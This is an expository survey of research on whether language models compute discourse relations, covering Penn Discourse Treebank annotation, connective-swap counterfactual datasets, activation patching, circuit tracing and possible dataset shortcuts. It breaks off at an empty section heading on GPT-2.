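# Testing whether language models compute discourse relations by swapping connectives and tracing circuits

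## Discourse relations, connectives and the question of what a model computes

In "Bob is hungry, so he goes to the canteen", "so" presents going to the canteen as a result of his hunger. If "but" replaces "so", that ending no longer makes sense, and a reader expects an obstacle to eating, as in "Bob is hungry, but the canteen is closed". *Discursive Circuits* (Miao and Kan, 2025) uses this pair to introduce Completion under Discourse Relation (CuDR), a task in which a language model has to choose the ending that suits the connective.

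A model that chooses correctly after both "so" and "but" has responded to the change of connective. It may have computed that one sentence needs a result and the other an obstacle, or it may only have learned that words like "closed" often follow "but". Researchers try to distinguish these possibilities by changing the connective, keeping the text before it the same, and looking for the parts of the model that transmit the effect of the change.

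### Relations, connectives and arguments

A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two stretches of text, such as cause, contrast or example. *DiscoExplorer* (Zeldes, 2026) gives a short text with two of them: "Kim left when Jin arrived. Jin is upset now." The word "when" marks the relation in time between Kim's departure and Jin's arrival. Readers also infer that Jin is upset because Kim left, although no word marks that relation.

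A connective is a word or phrase that marks a relation, like "when", "so" or "for example". The two spans of text that the relation links are called Arg1 and Arg2, short for "argument" in the grammatical sense. *A PDTB-Styled End-to-End Discourse Parser* (2010) describes the connective as a predicate that takes these two spans as arguments, much as the verb "push" takes someone who pushes and someone who gets pushed. Arg2 is the span to which the connective is syntactically attached, and Arg1 is the other one. In the example about Bob, Arg1 is "Bob is hungry" and Arg2 is "he goes to the canteen".

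Arg1 does not always come before Arg2 in the text. In "Because Bob is hungry, he goes to the canteen", the "because" clause is Arg2 although it comes first. Experiments on language models mostly avoid this complication, since the model reads Arg1 and a connective and then continues with Arg2. The continuation that fits the swapped connective ("the canteen is closed") is Arg2′.

### Three annotation frameworks

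Most of the texts and labels in this research derive from the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles in which annotators labelled discourse relations by hand. Prasad, Webber and colleagues (2019) released its third version, *Penn Discourse Treebank Version 3.0*. *The Penn Discourse Treebank 3.0 Annotation Manual*, by Webber, Prasad and colleagues, explains the labels and sorts relations into four top classes. The examples below are shortened from the manual.

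| Class | The link between the arguments | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | One gives the reason, explanation or justification for the other | The debt is equity and *therefore* isn't deductible |
| Comparison | They differ or resemble each other, or one goes against what the other led the reader to expect | The changes worked as expected, *even though* they didn't prevent a plunge |
| Expansion | One carries the account forward, for instance with an example, a detail or a restatement | Early computers were crude. Apple II owners, *for example*, used television sets as screens |
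| Temporal | One precedes, follows or overlaps the other in time | The executives squeezed in a few meetings *before* boarding the buses |

Each class has finer labels, some of which differ only in direction. For example, "because" and "so" both signal contingency, but "because" usually introduces the reason and "so" the result. The "but" in Bob's sentence marks concession, a kind of comparison in which one argument cancels a causal expectation that the other raises.

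The labels are partly a matter of convention. Annotators had trouble telling concession from contrast, so Webber and colleagues introduced a decision procedure that gives concession priority wherever both could apply. Among cases with an explicit connective in these two categories, the share labelled "contrast" fell from about 75% in the earlier version of the corpus to 22% in the third, although the newspaper articles were the same. Anyone who looks inside a model for "the concession relation" is therefore looking for a category whose boundary with contrast recently changed.

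Two other frameworks supply material for the same kind of experiment, and *eRST* (Zeldes, Aoyama and colleagues, 2024) compares them with the PDTB. Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST) arranges a whole document as a tree of relations and usually distinguishes a more prominent part, the nucleus, from a less prominent one, the satellite. Segmented Discourse Representation Theory (SDRT) builds a graph in which two stretches of text can have several relations at once. In "John bought an apartment. But he rented it.", the second sentence both continues the story and contrasts with the first. The PDTB does not combine individual relations into a larger tree or graph.

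### Where the word and the relation come apart

English connectives and discourse relations are far from matching one to one, as the counts in Webber and colleagues' manual show. If they did match, there would be little point in asking whether a model responds to the connective or to the relation.

Many connectives can mark the same relation. Result, the relation in Bob's first sentence, appears in the corpus with "so" (222 times), "thus" (111), "as a result" (78), "therefore" (26) and "consequently" (10), among others. A reader who understands a sentence with one of these connectives would also understand it with most of the others.

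A single connective can also mark several relations. Of the 200 cases of "since", 96 give only a reason, 83 mark only that one thing came after another, and 11 do both, as in a remark that currency markets have seen no disorder since the 1974 guidelines. The other 10 are adverbs, as in "hasn't been heard of since". "While" varies even more. Annotators read 163 of its 803 cases as purely about time, 346 as purely a comparison and 229 as both, and most of the remainder as plain conjunction. "Because" gives a reason in 833 of 837 cases, so an experiment that uses only "because" can hardly separate a model's response to the word from its response to the relation. Experiments with "since" and "while" can at least attempt to do so.

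Some discourse relations have no connective. Zeldes and colleagues repeat an example from the linguists Asher and Lascarides, "Max fell. John pushed him." Readers infer that the push caused the fall and happened first, even though it is mentioned second. The PDTB contains 21,782 such implicit relations and 24,240 explicit ones, and for the implicit ones the annotators added a suitable connective. They added "so" for a result 988 times, more than four times as often as it appears with that meaning in the original text. Causal relations are more often implicit than explicit in this corpus, as Zeldes notes, while concession is usually marked by a connective. A model trained on ordinary text has presumably seen many causal relations without a connective.

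Even when a connective is present, it may not express every relation between its arguments. In one example from the manual, a car executive wants his company to leave "the Detroit mentality and be part of the world mentality". "And" marks a conjunction, but the annotators also inferred an "instead", because the sentence rejects one mentality in favour of the other. This second relation comes from the content of the two arguments, so a rule based only on the word "and" would miss it.

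### The parts of a transformer

The models in these studies are transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a list of numbers to start from. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe the rest of the computation as a running sum. The list of numbers at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer of the model reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. After layer $\ell$ the stream holds

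$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ stands for the starting values, and $\text{Attn}_k$ and $\text{MLP}_k$ for what the two kinds of component in layer $k$ have added.

Each layer has several attention heads, which move information between positions. A head compares a "query" computed at one position with "keys" computed at others, turns the matches into weights, and brings in a weighted mix of information from those positions. An MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layer transforms the information at each position separately. So at "but" in "Bob is hungry, but", a head can bring in information about the hunger, and an MLP layer can combine it with what the stream already contains about "but".

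These models process text from left to right, and each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. This is convenient for the experiments because changing "so" to "but" leaves every internal value computed for the preceding "Bob is hungry" unchanged. Any effect of the change must start at the connective and pass to later positions.

At the final position, the model converts the residual stream into logits, which *For What Reason?* (Bhattacharyya and Wein, 2026) defines as the model's unnormalized scores for each possible output token. A higher logit means a more probable token. The logit difference is one answer's logit minus another's, and it measures how much more probable the model makes the first answer than the second. Most of the measurements use this difference.

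Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component contains the output of each earlier component as a separate term. An edge is the contribution of one earlier component to the input of a later one. Miao and Kan's example is the edge from MLP layer 20 to attention head 21.9 (head 9 in layer 21). A circuit is a small set of edges that researchers think produces some behaviour. To find the edges that matter, they use activation patching, in which they copy an internal value from one run of the model into another and check how the output changes. An edge that matters carries information that the model's choice depends on. Patching alone does not show whether that information is the identity of the word "but", a sign that the expected outcome fails, or a representation of concession.

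### Three hypotheses

Correct answers do not show that a model computes discourse relations, because it can often reach them through shortcuts. *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives* (2021) reported that models had reasonable accuracy on naturally occurring text but could not yet use higher-level pragmatic cues or reasoning. Those models are old, but shortcuts are still a problem. *WUGNECTIVES* (2025), a study of what models infer about unfamiliar entities from connectives, points out that most connectives meaning "earlier than" always follow the earlier event and precede the later one. A model that picks the event mentioned first will therefore appear to understand them.

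**Word association.** The simplest explanation is that the model has learned which continuations tend to follow which connectives. "But" raises the score of words like "closed", "so" raises the score of words about going and doing, and the content of Arg1 hardly matters. What the model had learned about "but" would then not need to carry over to "however", and associations learned from one sense of a connective might wrongly affect predictions when it is used in another. *WUGNECTIVES* hints at this. All the models in the study performed at chance on concession connectives, and the weakness seemed to persist when the same words appeared in a different sense. If the models had trouble only with concession as a relation, they should have done better on the other sense.

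Bhattacharyya and Wein built sentences on which the crudest form of this strategy fails. Their models fill a gap with "able" or "unable". After "John studied hard", the correct word is "able" if the connective is "so" and "unable" if it is "yet". After "She breaks rules", the answers are reversed, giving "so she was unable to join the team" and "yet she was able to join the team". Negating the verb ("She did not break rules") reverses the answers again. A model that had only associated "so" with "able" would get about half of a balanced set wrong.

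**A polarity switch.** These sentences still leave open a strategy that falls well short of understanding the relation. Suppose the model registers whether Arg1 is favourable or unfavourable and treats the connective as an instruction to keep that value or reverse it. Write $v$ for the verb (+1 if favourable, −1 if not), $n$ for negation (−1 if present, otherwise +1) and $c$ for the connective (+1 for "so", −1 for "yet"). The answer is then

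$$a = v \cdot n \cdot c$$

with +1 for "able" and −1 for "unable". For "She did not break rules, yet she was …" this gives (−1)(−1)(−1) = −1, "unable", which is right, and the rule gets the other combinations right as well. So success on the task counts against a fixed pairing of connective and answer, but a switch of this kind would succeed just as well as a model that grasped cause and concession.

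The switch has some basis in linguistics. One of the frameworks that Zeldes and colleagues survey, the Cognitive Approach to Coherence Relations, makes polarity one of the five dimensions along which relations differ, and describes concession as a negative causal relation. A model that tracked only polarity would capture a real component of the relation but miss the others, which sometimes determine what should follow a connective. "Bob is hungry because" needs a reason, such as a missed breakfast, and "Bob is hungry so" needs a result. Neither connective reverses anything, so a switch with two settings treats them alike. Nor does the switch help predict what should follow "for example" or "previously".

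**Computing the relation.** The most demanding hypothesis is that the model forms an internal state that represents the relation itself, and uses that state, together with the content of Arg1, to select the continuation. The state should be much the same after "so", "therefore" and "thus". It should differ between causal and temporal "since" once the text has made clear which is meant. Ideally, a similar state would also appear in "Max fell. John pushed him.", which has no connective. A state that researchers can read from the model's activations but that doesn't affect the continuation would not be enough. The state need not match the PDTB's labels, given how much trouble annotators had with some of them.

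A model could also mix these strategies. It might use a switch for "so" and "but", habits of wording for "in other words", and something closer to a relation for "because". Evidence about one pair of connectives is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

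## Building text pairs that differ in the connective

An experiment on connectives needs pairs of texts that are identical except for the connective but call for different continuations. Miao and Kan write the two members of a pair as

$$d_{\text{ori}} = (\text{Arg1}, \text{Arg2}, R, \text{Conn}) \qquad d_{\text{cf}} = (\text{Arg1}, \text{Arg2}', R', \text{Conn}')$$

where $R$ is the discourse relation, Conn is the connective, and the primes mark what changes in the counterfactual version. $R'$ has to differ from $R$, so replacing "so" with "therefore" would not give a pair in this sense.

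Arg1 stays fixed because changing it could alter the model's choice for reasons unrelated to the connective. The right ending also has to change sharply with the connective. In Miao and Kan's illustration, the probability of "he" minus the probability of "the" is +0.9 after "Bob is hungry, so" and −0.8 after "Bob is hungry, but". Copying an internal value from the "so" run into the "but" run raises the difference there from −0.8 to −0.7. That change of 0.1 is easy to interpret because the full gap between the runs is 1.7. If both endings were acceptable after both connectives, the gap would be small and the effect of any one component would be hard to tell from noise.

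The two endings begin with "he" and "the". A score based on first words can't distinguish endings that begin with the same word.

The tokens in the two texts should also line up, because patching normally copies a value from one position in a text to the same position in the other. This is harder when one connective has more tokens than the other.

### How Miao and Kan built the CuDR data

Miao and Kan started with passages whose discourse relations annotators had already labelled. They used four collections and produced 27,754 pairs.

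| Collection | Texts and labels | Relations | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDTB | Newspaper articles, Penn labels | 13 | 11,843 |
| GUM Discourse Treebank | Texts from many genres, Penn-style labels | 12 | 5,253 |
| GUM-RST | Texts from the same GUM corpus, RST labels | 17 | 6,805 |
| SDRT | Chat between players of the board game Catan, SDRT labels | 10 | 3,853 |

Each of the 13 Penn relations has one original connective and five swapped ones:

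| Relation | Original | Swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | however | because, for example, in other words, so, specifically |
| Contrast | by comparison | because, for example, in other words, so, specifically |
| Reason | because | by comparison, for example, however, in other words, so |
| Result | so | because, by comparison, for example, however, in other words |
| Conjunction | and | because, by comparison, however, instead, so |
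| Equivalence | in other words | because, by comparison, for example, however, so |
| Arg2 is an example | for example | because, by comparison, however, in other words, so |
| Arg1 gives the detail | in short | by comparison, however, in other words, instead, so |
| Arg2 gives the detail | specifically | by comparison, however, in other words, instead, so |
| Substitution | instead | because, for example, in other words, so, specifically |
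| Arg1 happens first | then | because, by comparison, for example, however, previously |
| Arg2 happens first | previously | by comparison, for example, however, so, then |
| Simultaneous | while | by comparison, for example, however, so, then |

The choice of swapped relations comes from *Discursive Socratic Questioning* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which tested models by asking them questions about pairs of events. Miao, Liu and colleagues needed questions with the answer "no", so for each relation they picked five others that clearly did not apply. As a result, CuDR never swaps some closely related connectives, such as "however" and "by comparison", or "for example" and "specifically". This avoids the dispute over concession and contrast, but it also means that CuDR can't show whether a model distinguishes the two.

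For the RST and SDRT collections, Miao and Kan mapped each label to a Penn relation and used its connectives. The 17 RST labels map to nine Penn relations and the 10 SDRT labels to eight. Some of the mapping is rough. Five RST labels, including evidence, motivation and evaluative comment, all become "reason", so they get "because". In one item from the Catan chat, the model has to continue "yay!!!!!" followed by "because" with "I don't care who wins now". Since all four collections use the same few connectives, circuits may transfer between them partly because of the shared words.

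GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, wrote every Arg2′ in the main data. Miao and Kan first tried the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but it did not follow the instructions. They gave GPT-4o-mini Arg1, the swapped connective and a description of the new relation, and told it to write a continuation with roughly as many words as the original Arg2, which it did not see. The continuation had to be coherent with Arg1, make the relation as easy to notice as possible, and avoid repeating the connective.

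Miao and Kan then dropped relations with fewer than 20 instances and pairs whose two endings were too similar. For the circuit experiments, they sampled up to 50 original passages per relation in each collection. With five swaps per passage, this gives up to 250 pairs.

### One item worked through

One passage in the PDTB reports that "Robert S. Ehrlich resigned as chairman, president and chief executive" and adds that he will stay on as a director and consultant. Annotators labelled the relation between these two statements as concession, presumably because a reader would expect someone who resigns from all three posts to leave the company.

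The original connective for concession is "however", and one of its five swaps is "so", which introduces a result. For this swap, GPT-4o-mini received the sentence about the resignation, the connective "so" and a description of the result relation. It wrote "the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward".

Both prompts begin with the same instruction to finish the text by choosing one of two options, and both list the same options. They differ only at the end:

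| | Original run | Counterfactual run |
|---|---|---|
| Arg1 | Ehrlich resigned from his three posts | Ehrlich resigned from his three posts |
| Connective | however | so |
| Right ending | Mr. Ehrlich will continue as a director and a consultant | the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward |
| Wrong ending | the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward | Mr. Ehrlich will continue as a director and a consultant |

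The remaining four swaps give four more pairs with the same Arg1 and the same original ending.

This item works fairly well. "So Mr. Ehrlich will continue as a director" is odd after a resignation, but "However, the company faced significant leadership challenges afterward" is less odd, because a reader could suppose the resignation was meant to end the company's troubles.

An item from the Catan chat is much weaker because both endings fit both connectives. Its Arg1 is "yep saturday's looking promising", and the original continuation, after "and", is "saturday evening good for me too". For "because", GPT-4o-mini wrote "the weather forecast predicts sunshine". The forecast follows "and" just as naturally, and the evening being free is a good reason for Saturday to look promising.

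The way Miao and Kan made the data allows this. They required Arg2′ to fit the swapped connective, but their prompt did not require it to be wrong after the original one. GPT-4o-mini also could not have ensured that the original Arg2 was wrong after the swapped connective, because it was never given the original Arg2.

The manual check had the same gap. One of the two authors looked at 40 random items, ten from each collection, and found that every Arg2′ suited its Arg1 and its swapped connective. The Saturday item passed. Even on this narrower criterion, 40 successes out of 40 are compatible with an error rate of up to about 7% at the 95% confidence level. The share of items with two acceptable answers could be considerably higher. It is probably highest for "and", since almost anything can follow it.

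### Shortcuts that the data leave open

A model could do well on CuDR by using shortcuts that have little to do with discourse relations. The shortcuts below are inferences from the published tables, prompt and sample items. Miao and Kan's experiments do not show that their model uses them.

The most serious limitation of these data is that each of the 13 relations has only one original connective. Every result item, for example, originally has "so", although writers in the PDTB also use several other connectives for results. Researchers who compare the original and counterfactual runs for result are therefore always comparing "so" with another word, and they can't tell from these data whether the connections in the circuit they find respond to results in general or only to "so".

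Another weakness comes from the advice in the generation prompt. Miao and Kan told GPT-4o-mini to try negation or a contrast signal for comparison relations, specific causes or results for contingency relations, and concrete details such as named entities for expansion relations. One of the resulting comparison endings is "most other employees were not granted any wage increase". A model could learn to match "however" with the option that contains "not" without considering Arg1. The test prompt lists both options in full, so the model can read the cue before it answers.

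The original Arg2 also comes from a newspaper, a conversation or a chat, while Arg2′ is generated. Miao and Kan describe the generated text as straightforward, with few rare words and simple sentences. Formatting may also help distinguish the two. In the 12 items they print, five of the generated endings finish with a full stop and none of the originals do. One original contains "though", which signals concession by itself.

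A model that can recognise the source of each option can score much better by using the connective alone. "And", "in short" and "while" never occur as swapped connectives, so the original text is always the right answer after them. After "so", the original text tends to be the wrong answer, because "so" is the original connective for only one relation and a swapped connective for 11.

If the 65 combinations of relation and swapped connective are equally common, a model could get 70% of the prompts right using only the connective. Each combination gives a pair of prompts, for 130 in total. The best rule based on the connective alone is to choose the original text after "and", "in short", "while", "then", "previously", "instead" and "specifically", and the generated text after the other six connectives. This rule gets 91 prompts right without using Arg1 or the meaning of either option.

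However, the rule is correct on 56 of the 65 counterfactual prompts (86%) and only 35 of the 65 original ones (54%). Miao and Kan's trained model scored about 80% on each set, so it can't have relied on this rule alone, though it may have combined the rule with other cues.

The order of the options could allow an even easier shortcut. Miao and Kan's template puts Arg2 before Arg2′ in both runs, and they do not mention shuffling the options. If the order never changes, a model can choose the first or second option based on the connective alone, without having to recognise generated text.

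Some evidence suggests that the model does not depend on the style of the generated text. The first author wrote 65 counterfactual endings by hand, five for each Penn relation, and compared them with the generated ones. The model behaved similarly on both sets as Miao and Kan patched in more connections from the original run. If its choices had depended mainly on GPT-4o-mini's style, its behavior on the two sets should have differed. But the hand-written endings were still composed to illustrate a relation, while the originals came from ordinary text. The hand-written endings also don't address the order of the options or the use of only one original connective per relation.

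Researchers could remove the difference in source by pairing two of the existing generated endings. Most passages have up to five, one for each swapped connective. For the passage about Ehrlich, the two options could be the ending written for "because" and the ending written for "so", presented once after each connective. Someone would still have to check that each ending is wrong after the other connective.

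### Connectives of different lengths

In 36 of the 65 combinations in the CuDR table, the original connective and its replacement have different numbers of words. "So" is one word, while "in other words" is three. Miao and Kan do not explain how they align the two runs in these cases. Their published list of connectives may also be slightly inaccurate, since "but" is the replacement in three of the 12 printed items and isn't on the list.

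Connectives of different lengths make texts hard to align for patching, as with "Bob is hungry, so" and "Bob is hungry, in other words". If researchers align the two from the beginning, the words before the connective match, but "so" is paired with "in", and "other" and "words" have no partner. If they align them from the end, "so" is paired with "words", and all the earlier words are off by two places. Patching would then transfer differences between unrelated words along with the effect of the connective.

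Miao and Kan used AutoCircuit, an open-source library for finding circuits. According to its guide, *Circuit Discovery*, prompts must be the same length if a circuit distinguishes between token positions. Miao and Kan's circuits don't distinguish positions. An edge from one attention head to another counts as one edge wherever in the text it operates, so their prompts can vary in length from item to item.

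The two connectives within a pair can still differ in length. AutoCircuit's *Ablation activations* code stores patching values separately for each position, so a longer connective has values with no obvious destination. The library can also average over all the tokens in a batch, which would avoid the problem but mix the connective's values with those from Arg1 and the two options. Miao and Kan report patching with a batch mean, but don't specify whether they averaged position by position or over all tokens. Until that is clear, results for pairs like "so" and "because" are easier to trust than results involving "in other words".

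Ignoring positions can also hide important edges. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that an edge can push the answer one way at one position and the opposite way at another, so its scores can cancel out when added together. They measured this effect in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. Allowing scores from different positions to cancel out changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, whereas rankings computed the same way on different samples of the data differed by only 3.9%.

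Haklay and colleagues describe two common ways to track positions. With full alignment, every text follows one template, such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where only the numbers and the noun vary. With partial alignment, the texts vary, but researchers mark a few tokens that play the same role in each.

Their own method extends partial alignment to spans of any length. Researchers or a language model divide each text into labelled spans, and the method adds up the scores within each span before averaging across texts. In one example, "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although one is longer. For CuDR, the spans could be the two options, Arg1, and the connective. "So" and "in other words" would then both count as the connective.

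This solves the problem of averaging over different items, but it does not determine which of the values at "in", "other" and "words" should replace the value at "so" within one pair. The simplest remedy is to use only connectives with the same number of tokens, which excludes more than half of the combinations. The choice of token positions also affects later steps, because *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) recommends that researchers who define a circuit at particular positions also test it at those positions.

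### The "able"/"unable" sentences

Bhattacharyya and Wein avoided most of these difficulties by using a much narrower set of sentences. They wrote a few example pairs by hand and had ChatGPT-4o produce more on the same pattern. Both sentences in a pair had to have the same number of words. They collected 130 items for training probes and another 30 for testing, and checked the test items by hand.

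Every item has the same two possible answers, the single words "able" and "unable", and neither reveals who wrote it. The text after the gap, such as "to join the team", is also the same in both runs.

The kind of verb, the presence of "not" and the choice of connective together give eight combinations.

| Arg1 | Connective | Sources of reversal | Number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John studied hard | so | none | 0 | able |
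| John studied hard | yet | yet | 1 | unable |
| John did not study hard | so | not | 1 | unable |
| John did not study hard | yet | not, yet | 2 | able |
| She breaks rules | so | unfavourable verb | 1 | unable |
| She breaks rules | yet | unfavourable verb, yet | 2 | able |
| She did not break rules | so | unfavourable verb, not | 2 | able |
| She did not break rules | yet | unfavourable verb, not, yet | 3 | unable |

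"So" appears in four rows, two with "able" and two with "unable". The same is true of "yet", of "not", and of each kind of verb. Two of the three factors together don't determine the answer either. After "so" with a favourable verb, for instance, the answer still depends on whether "not" is present. If the eight combinations are equally common, a model needs all three factors to do better than chance.

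But the polarity switch gets all eight rows right without any understanding of causes. It amounts to counting reversals and answering "able" when the number is even.

Sentences in which an unfavourable action helps someone would distinguish counting reversals from understanding the sentence. "He lied, so he was able to avoid punishment" has one reversal, so the counting rule predicts "unable", but a reader who sees how lying might help would choose "able". These sentences would fit the same template, but they would need careful checking because readers may disagree about what follows from a lie.

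The table also stops being balanced when only part of it is used. Among sentences with favourable verbs and no negation, "so" always goes with "able" and "yet" with "unable". Some of Bhattacharyya and Wein's main patching results come from sentences with favourable verbs, where a simple association with the connective may be enough to choose the right word. All four worked examples in their printed few-shot prompt also pair "so" with "able" or "yet" with "unable", so the prompt itself could teach the association.

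Alignment is easy when they swap "so" and "yet", which are short, common words and probably one token each. They also made some counterfactual texts by negating the verb, which can change the length. For example, "She did not break rules" is two words longer than "She breaks rules". Their patching experiments focused on two positions, the connective and the last token, which are easy to find in texts of any length. This is partial alignment in Haklay and colleagues' sense.

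### Natural or templated text

The main argument for natural text is coverage. CuDR includes 13 Penn relations and topics ranging from corporate resignations to board games. A mechanism that works across such varied material is more likely to play a part when the model processes ordinary writing. The model may use a mechanism found with "able" and "unable" only for a narrow type of exercise. Such a mechanism also provides little evidence about relations such as example or restatement, for which a similar two-way choice would be hard to construct.

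CuDR is less natural than its sources, though. The prompt puts an instruction and two options before Arg1, one of the options is generated, and a standard connective replaces whatever the writer used. Varied text also makes averages harder to interpret. If a model processes "because" differently after a newspaper sentence than after "yay!!!!!", an average over both may not describe either case accurately.

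Templated text lets researchers control which cues predict the answer. They can write out every combination, as in the table above, and check how well a given shortcut would perform. They can also keep the tokens aligned and limit answers to one word. Templates can also use invented words, as *WUGNECTIVES* does, to limit how much the model can draw on what it learned about the content in training.

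Templates are the better choice for the first experiments because control matters more than coverage when testing whether a model computes a relation or reacts to a word. They should include several connectives for each relation, which neither of these datasets does. Natural text is then useful as a second test. If a mechanism found with templates also accounts for the model's choices about Ehrlich's resignation, it is probably not just a shortcut for completing templates.

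## Checking that the model responds to the connective

Before tracing a circuit, researchers need to check that the model's answer changes with the connective, because tracing produces a circuit whether or not it does. Miao and Kan rank a model's edges by how much patching each one moves the score, and keep the top 1,000. They would still get 1,000 edges from a model that scored "he goes to the canteen" as the better ending after both "so" and "but". Those edges might carry noise, or small effects of the connective that cancel out before they reach the answer. They could not explain how the model picks the right ending after "but", because it picks the wrong one.

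### Scoring both members of a pair

A model that always prefers "he goes to the canteen" is right after "so" and wrong after "but". Its accuracy is 100% on the original prompts alone and 50% when the swapped prompts are included. A stricter score counts a pair as correct only when the model gets both prompts right. This model scores zero on that measure, while a model that guesses separately on each prompt scores about 25%.

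Many papers report only the two separate accuracies, but these still put limits on the stricter score. Let $p_{\text{ori}}$ and $p_{\text{cf}}$ be the accuracies on original and swapped prompts, $b$ the share of pairs with both answers right, and $w$ the share with both wrong. Adding the two accuracies counts each both-right pair twice and each half-right pair once, so

$$p_{\text{ori}} + p_{\text{cf}} - 1 = b - w$$

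In a both-wrong pair, the model changed its answer in the wrong direction. The difference $b - w$ is therefore the net share of pairs in which the connective moved the answer in the right direction. If it is close to zero, the connective has little consistent effect, even if one of the two accuracies is high.

Miao and colleagues built a similar safeguard into their 2024 question-answering test. For a passage in which changing prices frustrate a customer, they first ask whether the price changes are a reason for the frustration. The correct answer is yes. They then ask whether the two contrast, which should get a no, and whether the frustration is a result of the price changes, which should get the same answer as the first question. They multiply the scores for the three kinds of question, so a model that answers yes to every question gets zero. The best GPT model they tested, from the GPT-4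 generation, reached 41% of the ideal score on Penn Discourse Treebank passages.

### Early models on controlled pairs

The gap between ordinary accuracy and pair accuracy was very large in 2021, when Pandia, Cong and Ettinger published *Pragmatic competence of pre-trained language models through the lens of discourse connectives*. They tested eight BERT-type models, which fill a gap using the text on both sides of it. On 17,476 passages from the Penn corpus, the models had to rank the original connective above 65 others, and did so between 42% and 66% of the time, far above chance. But BERT and the related model RoBERTa often chose "and" by default, and no model scored above 34% on connectives that mark a result.

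The researchers then adapted 30 pairs of short stories from a psycholinguistic experiment. In one pair, Mr. Brown needs both glasses and shoes, and the glasses are more urgent. In one version he heads to the optician, which calls for "so" or "therefore". In the other he heads to the shoe store, which calls for a word like "however". This test reverses a connective swap, since the text changes and the model supplies the connective.

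The table gives the number of correct answers out of 30 for four of the models. The last column follows from the other three by the equation above.

| Model | Concessive right | Causal right | Both right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 22 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| ALBERT base | 27 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| RoBERTa large | 13 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 17 | 21 | 9 | 1 |

ALBERT base gave the same kind of connective in both versions of every story, so its 90% score on concession is misleading. Seven of the eight models got between 0 and 3 pairs right. The best, ALBERT xxlarge, got 9 (30%), which Pandia, Cong and Ettinger describe as narrowly above the 25% expected by chance.

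That comparison probably understates ALBERT xxlarge's performance a little. The model got 9 pairs completely right and 1 completely wrong, whereas guessing independently on each story would produce about as many of each. If its changes of answer were unrelated to the story, at least 9 out of 10 would go the right way only about 1% of the time. Some luck is likely, since it is the best of eight models, but it most likely responded to the difference in a minority of stories and not in the other 20.

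### Invented words

World knowledge is another way to get the right answer without using the connective. Take "Because I love fruits, I prefer mangos to kale." Asked whether mangos are fruits, a model can say yes without having read the sentence at all. In *WUGNECTIVES*, Brubaker, Sheffield and colleagues replaced such names with invented ones, so that only the sentence could supply the answer:

| Sentence | Are wugs leafy vegetables? |
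|---|---|
| Because I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | yes |
| Because I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | no |
| Although I hate leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | yes |
| Although I love leafy vegetables, I prefer wugs to daxes | no |

The second and third rows differ only in the connective, and the answer flips. The full set has 740 sentences with 41 connectives. Each sentence appears in 12 differently worded prompts, for 8,880 items in total. Some items are about categories ("I find feps such as blickets to be awful") or about which of two invented festivals started first.

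The researchers tested 17 open models with up to 14 billion parameters. On causal connectives, 13 of the 17 scored at least five percentage points above chance (50%). Most also scored above chance on temporal connectives, but the shortcut of picking the event mentioned first gives 92.5% accuracy on connectives like "before" and "then", and 56.4% on connectives like "after" and "once".

All 17 models were at chance on concession. The polarity switch would give the right answer in every row of the table, so these models apparently could not apply even that to unfamiliar words. They may treat "although" as if it were "because" and rely on "love" or "hate" alone, which would make them right on the causal rows and wrong on the concessive ones. Consistent with this, their accuracy often fell below 50% when "although" or "even though" opened the sentence. But it was closer to 50% over all concessive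 items, so this can't be the whole explanation.

Neither model size nor the connective's frequency in ordinary text explained the results. Training a model to reason step by step seemed to help. A version of Qwen2.5-14B trained on reasoning from the larger model DeepSeek-R1 did best on every type except concession, and was the only model above 75% on both directions of cause. However, the comparison is uneven because it was also the only model that wrote out its reasoning before answering.

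When the researchers replaced the invented words with real ones, scores rose and larger models did better than smaller ones. Scores on concession improved the least. The effect of size suggests that the larger models were using learned facts about mangos and kale, which the invented words were meant to prevent.

### Newer models

Recent tests of stronger models mostly ask for labels, which is a different skill from completing a sentence. In *DiscoTrack*, Bu, Levine and Zeldes (2025) asked GPT-5 to choose among 17 relation labels for two spans of a document. Without worked examples, it matched the annotators on 46% of the English items. When the text had no connective and GPT-5 had to supply one, or recognise that none would fit, it matched them 21% of the time. These figures probably understate the model's ability, because annotators disagree about labels and several connectives often suit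 the same gap.

*Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (October 2026) reported that GPT-5.5's scores varied greatly between relations. With four worked examples, the model scored about 0.9 on questions that ask for confirmation. It never scored above 0.29 on conditionals, though the test data had only 13 of them.

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) come closer to separating the connective from the relation in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*. They tested 25 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, alongside human participants in four languages, on sentences with "if" where only the content shows which relation the speaker means. People tend to conclude from "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50" that he won't get the money if he doesn't mow it. They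 conclude from "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven" that the pizza is there whether or not he is hungry.

People drew both conclusions. Some models kept to the strict logic of "if" and ignored the extra inference. Others applied one interpretation to both kinds of sentence, as one would expect from a model that reacts to the word. The strictly logical answer is harder to fault, since Mary's promise does not rule out Paul getting €50 for something else.

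The concession result comes from small open models, several generations behind the strongest ones, and the newer studies measure other things, so these findings don't show that the best current models fail to follow "although". The strongest models matter less for circuit tracing, because researchers need access to a model's internal values and usually work with small open models. They need to know whether the model they trace responds to the connective on the items they use.

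### GPT-2 before and after tuning

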